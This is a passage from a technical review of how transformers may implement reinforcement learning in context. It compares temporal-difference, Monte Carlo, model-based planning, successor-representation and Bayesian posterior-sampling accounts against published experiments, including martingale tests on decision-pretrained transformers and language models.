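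However, the trace in their result, $e_j = \lambda e_{j-1} + \phi_j$, omits the discount factor, although the same paper gives the standard trace, with $\gamma\lambda$, in its background section. Setting $\lambda = 1$ in this mask therefore doesn't give Monte Carlo unless $\gamma$ is also 1. Suppose an agent goes from X to Y with no reward, then gets a reward of 1 on leaving Y, and the episode ends. If the discount factor is 0.5 and both value estimates start at zero, the only non-zero TD error is 1, at Y. The return from X is 0.5, so a Monte Carlo correction should pass half of that error back to X, but a mask with $\lambda = 1$ passes back all of it.

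This is easy to fix, because the theorem holds for any decay in the mask. A decay of $\gamma\lambda$ gives the textbook algorithm, and a decay of $\gamma$ gives Monte Carlo. The match with Monte Carlo is exact only if the record runs to the end of the episode. If it stops $K$ steps after a visit, the correction still includes the estimate for the last state, weighted by $\gamma^K$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that weight is about 0.04 when $K = 30$ and 0.81 when $K = 2$. The mask also does not reset between episodes, so it suits a single trajectory.

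A Monte Carlo mask would reduce the number of layers needed. With one feature per state and a decay of $\gamma$, a single layer carries the effect of a reward back to every earlier state, whereas the TD(0) network needs one layer per transition. If the record visits all states equally often, one layer with the right learning rate outputs the exact average return. But Wang and colleagues set the mask by hand, and they leave open whether a network would learn TD($\lambda$) through training.

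### What training with Monte Carlo returns produced

No published study appears to show a trained transformer running a Monte Carlo method in its forward pass. In the closest experiment, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trained 30-layer linear transformers, with all layers sharing weights, on random variants of Boyan's chain. Some runs used temporal-difference (TD) learning as the outer algorithm, while others trained the network to predict Monte Carlo returns, each computed from a separate 200-step trajectory. After 20,000 tasks, the weights averaged over 20 trials matched those of in-context TD in both versions, and even the noise in the matrices looked similar. The paper also proves that these weights minimise both training losses as the number of layers goes to infinity.

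The original TD experiment left open whether the inner algorithm was a copy of the outer one. Here the outer algorithm was Monte Carlo and the inner one was still TD, which largely rules out copying, at least for this small architecture. The result doesn't show that transformers generally implement TD rather than Monte Carlo. The training prompts listed every state once, with its expected reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. They contained no trajectories, so the network had no sequence of rewards to add up and no returns to average. A fair comparison would need sampled episodes that run to the end and a network that can learn its own mask. Softmax attention doesn't imply averaging either, because *Beyond Linear Attention* constructs a two-headed softmax layer that performs a batch form of TD.

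Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give a Monte Carlo reading of transformers trained to imitate learning histories. (This is a different group from the one that compared exploration in people and language models.) They treat the network's activations as a set of temporary weights $z_t$ that changes as the record grows, roughly as

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \alpha\,\hat G_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t).$$

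This is a policy-gradient step, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the return $\hat G_t$ that followed it. Zhang and colleagues call the correspondence a working interpretation, not a formal equivalence, and support it with behavioural evidence. Algorithm Distillation networks sometimes lose much of their reward from one test episode to the next, as one would expect if they relied on noisy returns from a few episodes.

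To address this, they train the network to predict a value as well as an action, and write that prediction into the record after every step. They prove that a one-step target built on the true value never has more variance than the full return. In one set of grid mazes, average return rose from 0.865 with Algorithm Distillation to 0.902, and their measure of instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. The spread between mazes was larger than either difference. The value label is also the average return of the source policy at that stage of training, the same for every state, so it may help mainly by giving the network a measure of how competent the behaviour in its context is. The results are consistent with the Monte Carlo reading, but also with other explanations.

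### Planning with an estimated model

A model-based method first estimates how the world works. If $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ counts how often it then reached $s'$, the natural estimates are

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{i:\,(s_i,a_i)=(s,a)} r_i.$$

It then computes values from these estimates by repeating a step called a Bellman backup:

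$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a').$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the estimated value of an action when the planner looks $k$ steps ahead. Suppose that from state X, going left leads to A and then to G, which has a reward of 1, while going right leads to B and then to H, which has no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The first backup gives G a value of 1, the second gives A a value of 0.9, and the third gives a value of 0.81 to going left from X. This works even if the agent has only gone from X to A in one episode and from A to G in another. A Monte Carlo learner would then have no return that starts at X and reaches G, so it would have no basis for preferring left.

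A transformer can get the estimates $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ in much the same way as it could average returns. Attention finds earlier visits to the same state and action, but retrieves the next state and reward instead of the return. If 8 of 10 matching visits led to state A, the lookup puts a weight of 0.8 on A.

Looking several steps ahead is harder. The result of each lookup becomes the query for the next, so a plan of $H$ steps needs roughly $H$ rounds of attention within one forward pass. The network could search forward from the current state when it has to choose, or it could compute values earlier and look them up at the decision. But with a causal mask, a position can't use anything that comes after it, so a plan stored early in the record goes out of date when the agent finds a better reward, and the network would have to rebuild it at later positions.

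The prompts in *Towards Provable Emergence* contained an exact model of the task, and for such prompts the in-context TD weights carry out planning. With one feature per state, the update in each layer reduces to

$$w(s) \leftarrow r(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,w(s'),$$

which is the Bellman backup for a fixed policy. After 30 layers with a discount factor of 0.9, the remaining error is at most about 4% of the largest value. Researchers call this network a TD learner because of its weights, and with these inputs it is also a planner. On sampled records, too, batch TD has a close connection to planning with a fitted model.

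### A transformer built to run UCB-VI

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, construct a transformer that plans and explores. It runs UCB-VI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, an algorithm with near-optimal guarantees for tasks with a limited number of states. Before each episode, UCB-VI estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and works backwards from the last step of the episode:

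$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; \hat R(s,a) + b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The episode has $H$ steps, and $h$ is the current one. The bonus $b(s,a)$ is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. The minimum caps each value at the largest possible return of an episode. Because the backup includes the bonus, an unexplored region raises the value of the states that lead to it, so the agent deliberately heads for that region.

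The transformer matches a slightly randomised version of this algorithm exactly, using $2H + 8$ layers, which suggests two layers for each backward step and a fixed number for everything else. Its width and number of attention heads per layer are on the order of $HS^2A$, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. For Dark Room, with 81 squares, five actions and 20 steps, that means 48 layers with something like 656,000 heads each. The transformer also uses ReLU-based attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, instead of softmax.

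Lin, Bai and Mei also bound the reward lost by a transformer that has learned from recorded UCB-VI histories. One term in the bound accounts for imperfect imitation and shrinks as the number of training histories grows. For 100 episodes of Dark Room, however, this term exceeds the maximum possible reward until there are about $10^{27}$ histories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Algorithm Distillation learned Dark Room from 2,000 histories. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the histories, but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

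Wang and colleagues object that the construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence any pretraining would produce it. *Towards Provable Emergence* repeats the objection. This is a good argument against using the construction to explain what trained networks do, but it doesn't count against the claim that a transformer has the capacity to run UCB-VI. A trained network could also imitate UCB-VI well with quite different weights. Nobody has shown that training produces Wang and colleagues' own TD($\lambda$) network either.

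### Planning by calling the network repeatedly

Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, did train a transformer to model its environment, and then planned with its predictions. Their method, Distillation for In-Context Planning, starts from networks that learn to imitate, such as Algorithm Distillation, and adds a second term to the training loss:

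$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log g_\theta\big(r_t^{(n)}, o_{t+1}^{(n)}, R_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, o_t^{(n)}, a_t^{(n)}, h_{t-1}^{(n)}\big).$$

The second term trains the network to predict the next reward $r_t$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the total remaining reward $R_t$ in the episode, given the history and the chosen action. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$).

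At test time, a program outside the network uses it to propose candidate actions, then to predict the likely result of each one. The program appends these imagined steps to the history and repeats the process. In the Dark Room tasks, the program tried all five actions at each imagined step and kept the ten best paths, ranked by their predicted rewards so far plus the predicted reward still to come. The agent took the first action on the best path, observed the actual result and planned again.

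Son and colleagues report that planning improved results in Dark Room and two variants. One variant shuffles the effects of the five actions, so the agent has to find out what each one does. They also tested five simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three splits of the data. The In-context Decision Transformer is an imitation method whose network chooses high-level decisions that each guide several actions.

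| Network | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 86 | 88 | 96 | 67 | 73 |
| with planning | 84 | 87 | 97 | 71 | 83 |
| In-context Decision Transformer | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| with planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Planning added an average of about 2 points to the first network and 5 to the second. When the training histories came from a different source algorithm, which Son and colleagues hadn't tuned for these tasks, the In-context Decision Transformer averaged 34% without planning and 36% with it.

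The robot-arm results are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. For these tasks the program sampled ten actions and looked only one step ahead, so it ranked them by the predicted total reward after each action and did not use the predicted next observation. The network is choosing the action with the highest estimated value, and it learned those estimates from complete returns. Only the searches in the Dark Room family join several predicted steps together.

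The network's predictions of rewards and observations grew more accurate as the context got longer, up to 1,000 steps, so it does infer something about the dynamics of a new task from the record. But when Son and colleagues kept the extra training term and switched off the search, the network did about as well as the networks without a model. Its predictions did little to improve the actions it chose directly. This is evidence that a transformer can learn a model in context, but the planning here happened in the program around it.

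### The successor representation

A successor representation lies between averaging returns and planning with a full model. For a policy $\pi$, it is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[S_t = s'] \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right], \qquad v_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,r_\pi(s').$$

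The indicator $\mathbf{1}[S_t = s']$ is 1 when the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_\pi(s')$ is the expected reward on leaving $s'$. An agent can learn the table with TD updates in which visits take the place of rewards. Its predictions about where it will go are then separate from the reward it expects on leaving each state.

In the example with X, A and G, the row for going left from X is 1 for X, 0.9 for A and 0.81 for G. Multiplying the row by the rewards gives 0.81, the same as the planner's answer. Suppose the agent then visits G and later H, without passing through X, and learns that the reward at G is now 0 and the reward at H is 1. The table is still correct, so the value of going left falls to 0 and the value of going right rises to 0.81. A planner would also switch to going right, but a Monte Carlo learner would keep going left because it has no new return that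 starts at X.

A planner and the successor representation respond differently when the routes change. Suppose the rewards are back to their original values, but the agent starts at A and at B and finds that A now leads to H and B to G. A planner combines the new steps and goes right. An agent using the successor representation still has G in the row for going left, so it goes left and earns nothing. To correct the row, it has to travel from X again or replay old transitions from memory.

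The table also depends on the policy. If A has a second exit that the agent used to avoid, and the agent learns that the room behind it now has a reward of 10, a planner sends the agent there. But the old table shows no future visits to that room, so the reward adds nothing to the value of going left.

This scheme is attractive for a transformer because it computes the look-ahead in advance. If the activations at X already overlap with those at A and G, one lookup can connect X to a reward several steps away. Researchers have reported signs of such a representation inside Meta's Llama language models. Experiments that change the rewards or routes halfway through a task can help distinguish it from full planning.

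## The Bayesian account and the tests it faces

Temporal-difference, Monte Carlo and model-based methods all start from the record in the context. A network trained on many tasks can also store in its weights how common each kind of task was in training. On the Bayesian account, the network combines this information with the record according to the rules of probability. The argument for this account starts from the training loss.

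### Why training favours the posterior

Suppose a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a record of play, trains on two equally common kinds of slot-machine game. In one kind, machine A pays out on 65% of plays and machine B on 30%. In the other, the rates are swapped. Some training examples have a record of three plays of B, with a win, a win and a loss in that order. If B is the better machine, this record has a probability of 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.148. If A is better, the probability is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.063. So about 70% of these examples have the label B. Because the network receives the same input in all of them, its loss is lowest if it gives B a probability of 70%.

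The general case works the same way. Let $D$ be the record, $a^*$ the best action, which serves as the label, and $M(a \mid D)$ the probability that the network gives to action $a$. Averaged over the training examples with record $D$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_a P(a^*{=}a \mid D)\,\log M(a \mid D) \;=\; H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the label is, and the network can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when

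$$M(a \mid D) = P(a^*{=}a \mid D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible tasks and $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for task $\tau$. The posterior $P(\tau \mid D)$ is proportional to how common the task was in training, times the probability of the record in that task. Drawing an action from these probabilities gives the same result as drawing a task from the posterior and playing its best action, which is posterior sampling. In a bandit this is Thompson sampling, which plays each machine with the probability that it is the best one.

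The Bayesian account explains how a network can exploit structure that nobody described to it. Lee and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose average payouts all depended on a few hidden numbers, so playing one machine gave information about the others. The training records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this link. The trained network still did much better than that sampler, and nearly as well as LinUCB, an algorithm that receives the hidden structure as an input. On the Bayesian account, the network uses the link because tasks without it never occurred in training, so the posterior gives them no probability.

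The result depends on the label. In Algorithm Distillation, the label is the learning algorithm's next action, so a network minimizes the loss by reproducing the algorithm's action probabilities, whether or not the algorithm is Bayesian.

### Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal play

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made the general argument before Decision-Pretrained Transformers existed. If a network with memory learns to predict sequences, each from a randomly chosen source, its best possible predictions average those of all the sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the predicted chance of heads after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$. The total log-loss of such a weighted average exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most $\log(1/P(\theta))$,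 where $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability of the true source. With 1,000 equally likely sources, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats, however long the sequence.

Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent that lead to different behaviour. Training on the best actions gives a Thompson sampler. Training on reward alone, as in the 2016 bandit experiments, pushes the network towards Bayes-optimal play, which maximises expected total reward under the posterior, including the later benefit of anything the network learns.

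In the game with two kinds of machine, the expected payout after the win, win and loss on B is 0.545 for B and 0.405 for A. Both machines are equally informative, so a Bayes-optimal agent plays B. A Thompson sampler still plays A on 30% of such rounds, which lowers its expected payout by about 0.04 per round. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer that played like a Bayes-optimal agent would therefore depart from its training objective, even though it would earn more.

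A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to risk because it considers only the average return, and it treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified the training procedure to change the objective and obtained agents that, like people, are sensitive to both risk and missing knowledge.

### When the match with posterior sampling is exact

The derivation assumes that the network reaches the lowest possible loss. In Lee and colleagues' theorem, this means that for every record and state, the network's action probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities in the training distribution. They justify this by noting that a transformer of bounded complexity that minimises the loss approaches these probabilities as the number of training examples goes to infinity. The training data must also cover every situation the theorem deals with.

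A further condition, called compliance, is that the policy that chose the actions in the records may use what it has observed so far, but no inside knowledge of the task. If an expert who knew the answer had supplied some of the plays, the choice of machine would itself be evidence, and eight plays of B would favour B even if the network ignored the rewards. Under compliance, random play and a learning algorithm lead to the same ideal network, as long as they can produce the same records.

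Lee and colleagues also trained a network on records that included expert play, and it behaved like a pessimistic algorithm that avoids rarely tried actions. Avoiding them is reasonable when experts produced some of the records, but it differs from the Thompson sampling in the theorem.

In tasks with several steps, posterior sampling draws a task at the start of an episode and follows that task's best policy to the end. A network that receives only the record and the current state in effect draws a new task at every step. Suppose a record from Dark Room, the grid with an invisible goal, leaves two possible goals in opposite corners. A posterior sampler walks to one of them, while an agent that redraws at every step wanders between the two. To fix this, Lee and colleagues' theorem adds the states and actions of the current episode to the input, which makes each sequence of states and actions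 as likely under the network as under posterior sampling. Their experiments used the simpler input, which they call a convenient approximation. For bandits the two versions are identical, because an episode has only one step.

For networks that fall short of the ideal, the imitation bound of Lin, Bai and Mei also covers Thompson sampling. Over $T$ rounds, the trained network's total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most a constant times

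$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of networks, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best network in that class, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The factor $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the choices in the training records differ from those of Thompson sampling. If the records come from uniformly random play on five machines, $\mathcal{R}$ grows almost fivefold with each round after Thompson sampling has settled on one machine, so the bound is useless over 500 rounds. The theorem shows what the error depends on, but it doesn't predict how closely a real network should match Thompson sampling.

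### Outputs and the steps behind them

The argument from the loss determines which outputs are best, but not how the network computes them. For the three plays of B, a network could get 70% by comparing the likelihoods of the two kinds of game. It could also count the plays, keep a running estimate of B's payout with temporal-difference errors, and convert the count and the estimate to the same 70%.

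*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Decision-Pretrained Transformer's decisions as equivalent to going through the steps of posterior sampling, including the random draw of a task. This describes the distribution of actions correctly, but the forward pass can't contain that draw, because a network with frozen weights always gives the same probabilities for the same input. The only random draw happens when a program outside the network picks an action from those probabilities.

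The best evidence about internal quantities comes from recurrent networks. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained such networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each with 20-step episodes and a known Bayes-optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from that solution. A Bayes-optimal coin predictor only needs to remember the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state. To compare a network's memory states with these Bayesian states, the researchers trained small decoders to convert the network's states into the Bayesian ones and back, and checked whether the converted states still produced the right outputs.

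Converting the network's state to the Bayesian one worked well on nearly all tasks, but converting in the other direction often didn't. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, such as the order of the tosses. Training doesn't push a network to discard such details if they do no harm, and a transformer has even less need to discard them because the whole record stays in its input.

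Even in the successful direction, decoders could often convert an untrained network's memory almost as accurately as a trained network's, probably because a large random network gives each history a distinct memory state from which a decoder can recover the counts. Finding the counts in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to track them.

### Two properties of every posterior sampler

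Some properties hold for every posterior sampler, whatever its prior, so researchers can check a network for violations without knowing what prior it might have learned. Chen and colleagues derive two such properties.

Sufficient-statistic invariance means that the action probabilities depend on the record only through the quantities that determine the posterior. For ordinary slot machines, these are the number of plays and the total reward of each machine. So a loss on A followed by a win on B must lead to the same probabilities as the same two results in reverse order.

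If the rewards are amounts of money with normally distributed noise of known size, different amounts can also be equivalent. Suppose machine A paid 0.2 and 0.8 in one record, and 0.5 twice in another. The likelihood of each record depends on the squared distances from the machine's unknown average $\mu$:

$$(0.2-\mu)^2 + (0.8-\mu)^2 = 0.68 - 2\mu + 2\mu^2, \qquad 2\,(0.5-\mu)^2 = 0.50 - 2\mu + 2\mu^2.$$

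The two expressions differ by 0.18 for every value of $\mu$. This difference changes the likelihood of every candidate average by the same factor, which cancels when Bayes' rule normalises the posterior.

Under the martingale property, a posterior sampler that generates further rounds from its own predictions must, on average, end up with the action probabilities it started with. After the win, win and loss, the probability that B is better is 0.70, and the predicted chance of a win on the next play of B is 0.545. A win would raise the 0.70 to 0.84 and a loss would lower it to 0.54. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.70 again. If the average were 0.75, the learner would be growing more confident from data it had generated itself.

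### The martingale test on language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already applied the martingale test to language models. Their tasks involved only prediction, with no choices or rewards. They gave each model a sequence of 50 zeros and ones from a source with a fixed rate of ones (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and let it continue the sequence for 25 or 100 steps. If the model were Bayesian about such a source, its expected value for every later step would equal its expected value for the next one. They compared each model's drift with the range that a Bayesian reference model produced through the same sampling procedure.

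Over 25 steps, most of the models (Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more frequent over 100 steps. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

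Falck and colleagues expected some failures over long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would have a 22% chance of making at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers before computing their statistics, so occasional errors are unlikely to explain the failures on normally distributed numbers.

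A further test measured whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian model. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate, and also did best on the martingale test with zeros and ones. The researchers suggest that the older GPT-3 may have done better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because those two had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

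All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was trained to predict sequences from random sources. Their failures show that next-token prediction on ordinary text didn't make them Bayesian about coin tosses. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer is a fairer model to test, because the derivation applies directly to its training.

### The tests on Decision-Pretrained Transformers

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, on three types of bandit. The first had five machines with normally distributed rewards, and the second had five machines that either paid out or didn't. The third was a linear bandit with ten machines, whose features were known and whose payouts depended on two hidden numbers. Contexts ran up to 500 rounds, or 200 for the linear bandit.

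An ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rounds. To apply the martingale test, the researchers built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ is trained to predict the best action and its reward, and GDPT is trained to predict the next action and reward in histories generated by a Thompson sampler.

For the invariance test, they drew 5,000 bandits with one record each, and changed each record without altering any machine's number of plays or total reward. One change sorted the rounds from lowest reward to highest. The other replaced each machine's rewards with their average plus random noise that sums to zero. They tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. For the martingale test, they took one starting record, let the network continue it 5,000 times, and tested whether the average action probabilities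 at the end equalled those at the start. The table shows how many of these tests rejected the Bayesian prediction at the 5% level.

| Network | Learns to predict | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | best action | 56 of 56 | not possible |
| DPT′ | best action and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | next action and reward | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

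GDPT passed only 2 of the 15 tests in that group, both on machines with binary rewards, using starting records that the network had collected itself. On machines with normally distributed rewards, it failed every test, even though its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

Sensitivity to order doesn't seem to fully explain these failures. A transformer with position information can easily treat early and late rounds differently, so Chen and colleagues built versions of the first two networks that can't use order. They removed the position information, let every round attend to every other, and averaged the results, so sorting the record made no difference. In the normal-reward bandits where they tried this, both networks still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ failed every martingale test.

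### What the failures show

The p-values are extreme, often below $10^{-100}$, but a p-value depends on both the size of a deviation and the number of samples. With 5,000 pairs and five machines, a p-value of $10^{-100}$ means that the average shift is about 0.3 times its typical variation between records. The average shift is then about 0.003 if a transformation usually moves a probability by about 0.01, and 0.03 if it usually moves it by 0.1. Only the larger shift would be a substantial departure from posterior sampling, but the p-value is the same for both. Chen and colleagues tabulate only p-values and show the size of the martingale deviations in graphs.

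The invariance test can also be too lenient. It checks only whether the average change is zero, so large changes that cancel across records would pass.

Both transformations produce records that would rarely have appeared in training. If a machine pays on 10 of 20 plays, the wins and losses can come in 184,756 orders, and sorting always gives the one with all the losses first. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1 before centring, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the real rewards. The loss puts almost no weight on such records, so a network could match the posterior very closely on typical records and still depart from it on these. This also weakens the result with the order-blind networks, because they failed on the noisier records. An exact posterior sampler would not be affected, so the tests do rule out Lee and colleagues' idealised assumption,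 which covers every record.

The martingale test uses no artificial records, but for DPT′ it has a different flaw. Suppose machine A is known to pay half the time, and machine B pays either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. An exact posterior sampler plays each with probability 0.5. DPT′ learns the reward of the best action, so its imagined reward for B is the one B would give if B were the best machine, a win 90% of the time. A win moves the probability of playing B to 0.9 and a loss moves it to 0.1, so the average after an imagined play of B is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Half of the imagined rounds use A, which leaves the probability at 0.5, so the overall average is 0.66 instead of 0.5. Even an exact posterior sampler would fail the test with this reward prediction, so the 80 failures of DPT′ are weak evidence about whether it is Bayesian.

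GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it predicts what comes next in real records, but its results on normally distributed rewards are hard to interpret. The machines' true averages were spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the Thompson sampler that Lee and colleagues used for such bandits assumes a normal prior. If Chen and colleagues' sampler did the same, a perfect GDPT would learn actions that fit one prior and rewards that fit another, and its probabilities would drift slightly. Even an exact posterior sampler would then differ somewhat from the Thompson sampler in their comparison.

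The machines that either pay or don't pay give the cleanest test, because there the Thompson sampler uses the same type of prior as the task generator. GDPT's failures were also weakest there. Of the 15 tests with self-collected records, seven had p-values above 0.01, and only eight would still count as failures after a standard correction for multiple tests. But all the tests that started from records of 200 or more rounds failed, with p-values below $10^{-23}$. These failures are the study's strongest evidence that a trained network deviates from posterior sampling under its own predictions. However, each test used a single starting record, so the tests can't show whether the drift has a consistent direction across records or varies from one to the next, as ordinary approximation error would.

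Chen and colleagues tested only bandits and list tasks with states as future work. In such tasks, the sufficient statistics would include how often each action led to each state, which is much more to track than a few totals.

### The approximate Bayesian's reply

Nobody expects a small transformer to match a posterior exactly. A defender of the Bayesian account can argue that the theorem describes a limit and that real networks come close to it. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the deviations, which we can sensibly judge in two ways.

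One measure of these deviations is the reward the network loses. If its probabilities are off by 0.01 on two machines whose average payouts differ by 0.35, it loses at most 0.0035 payouts per round, or 1.75 over 500 rounds. Random play would lose about 87. By this measure a deviation of 0.01 hardly matters, which fits GDPT's low regret.

A better way to judge which algorithm the network runs is to compare its behavior with what the rival accounts predict. Suppose a learner starts from an estimate of 0 and corrects it by 10% of the error after each play, like a temporal-difference method with a constant learning rate. Its estimate is 0.65 after ten losses and then ten wins, but 0.23 after ten wins and then ten losses. Reordering the record therefore changes this learner's estimate by 0.42, while a posterior sampler's estimate stays the same. A network whose probabilities change by 0.003 when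 the record is sorted is much closer to the posterior sampler, even if the test rejects posterior sampling with a p-value of $10^{-100}$. If they changed by 0.2, an order-sensitive learning rule would become the better explanation.

The reply also needs its own predictions, since "approximately Bayesian" could otherwise describe any network that plays well. If the deviations are approximation error, they should shrink as the network and the training set grow, and they should be smallest on the kinds of record that were common in training. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Wakayama and Suzuki that makes this idea precise. It splits a network's in-context error into the error even a perfect Bayesian would make and a remaining "Bayes gap", and it bounds the gap for a simplified transformer. The exact posterior is easy to compute for machines that either pay or don't, so a researcher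 could measure the gap directly by comparing that posterior with the network's probabilities on ordinary records at several network sizes.

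## The view that no single textbook algorithm fits

A network that departs from a textbook algorithm may be approximating it or doing something else. We can rarely tell which from its choices alone, so the best evidence that it is doing something else comes from inside the planning transformer that Fang studied with Kanaka Rajan. Small transformers trained to predict sequences without rewards also support this view, because researchers have found several strategies competing in them during training.

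### Learning a new maze from one reward

Fang and Rajan used a transformer with three layers and vectors of 512 numbers. They trained it, like a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the best action in the current state. The tasks were 5-by-5 grids and mazes with 127 states that branch in two at every junction. Each environment had new sensory codes, the vectors that identify each place, so the network had to work out from the record which places were neighbours.

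Once the record contained a single reward, the network's return was close to the best it ever reached. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, was slower, as was a deep Q-network, which computes the estimates with a neural network. The tabular method is slower because each pass along a route carries the reward back only one step, so if the reward is six steps from the entrance, the choice at the entrance improves on the sixth pass.

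That comparison is weak evidence about the algorithm, however, because the transformer had already trained on many grids and mazes, while the Q-learners started each one with no knowledge. A better clue is that the transformer took shortcuts in over 60% of the grid tests, compared with 2% by chance.

Suppose an agent walks two squares up, one right and two down, and finds a reward. The reward is one square right of the start, but the record contains only the five-step route. An agent that repeats remembered successes will take the five steps again. So will a planner that relies on counted transitions, because it has no record of stepping right from the start. To take the shortcut, a network must have learned from its training tasks that the places form a grid.

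### The evidence against values and against search

If the network learned values in context, a probe should be able to read a state's value from its activations. In the mazes this worked only for states within two or three steps of the reward. A failed probe is usually weak evidence, since the activations may encode the value in a form the probe can't read. Here the distance is informative, because in-context TD carries a reward back one step per layer, so three layers would give values up to three steps away. The result therefore doesn't rule out shallow temporal-difference learning near the reward, but the network also chose well much further out, where those values could not have reached.

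A planner that searches when it chooses an action needs information about the states between the agent and the goal. Fang and Rajan used an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and found that these intermediate states contributed little to the network's choices. They then blocked attention to these states, and the choices were no worse.

This is fairly good evidence against a step-by-step search at decision time. It doesn't show that the intermediate states never mattered, because the network could have used them earlier, while processing the record, and kept only the result.

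### A map for the grids and tags for the mazes

Fang and Rajan propose a different mechanism for each kind of task. In the grids, the activations formed a map of the places that aligned with the maps of other grids, even though the sensory codes differed. The network could then compare its position with the reward's and move according to the angle between them.

In the mazes, the network tagged stored transitions that lay on the path to the reward, and the tags spread outward from it. At a junction, the network only needs to look up which onward transition is tagged. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching, in which the memory tokens (the positions in the input that hold past transitions) store results of computation as well as raw experience.

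In-context TD also stores its errors at the positions of past transitions, so the storage location alone does not separate this network from the textbook accounts. This network differs by storing a mark for "on the path" instead of an error or a value.

### Whether the tags are planning done early

A simple rule would produce such tags. Let $T(s)$ be 1 if the agent should pass through state $s$ on its way from the entrance to the reward, and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero everywhere, repeat

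$$T_{k+1}(s) = \max\Big\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ holds the reward}],\ \max_{s' \in \text{onward}(s)} T_k(s')\Big\},$$

where $\text{onward}(s)$ contains the places one step deeper into the maze. The first pass tags the reward's location, the second tags the junction before it, and the seventh tags the entrance.

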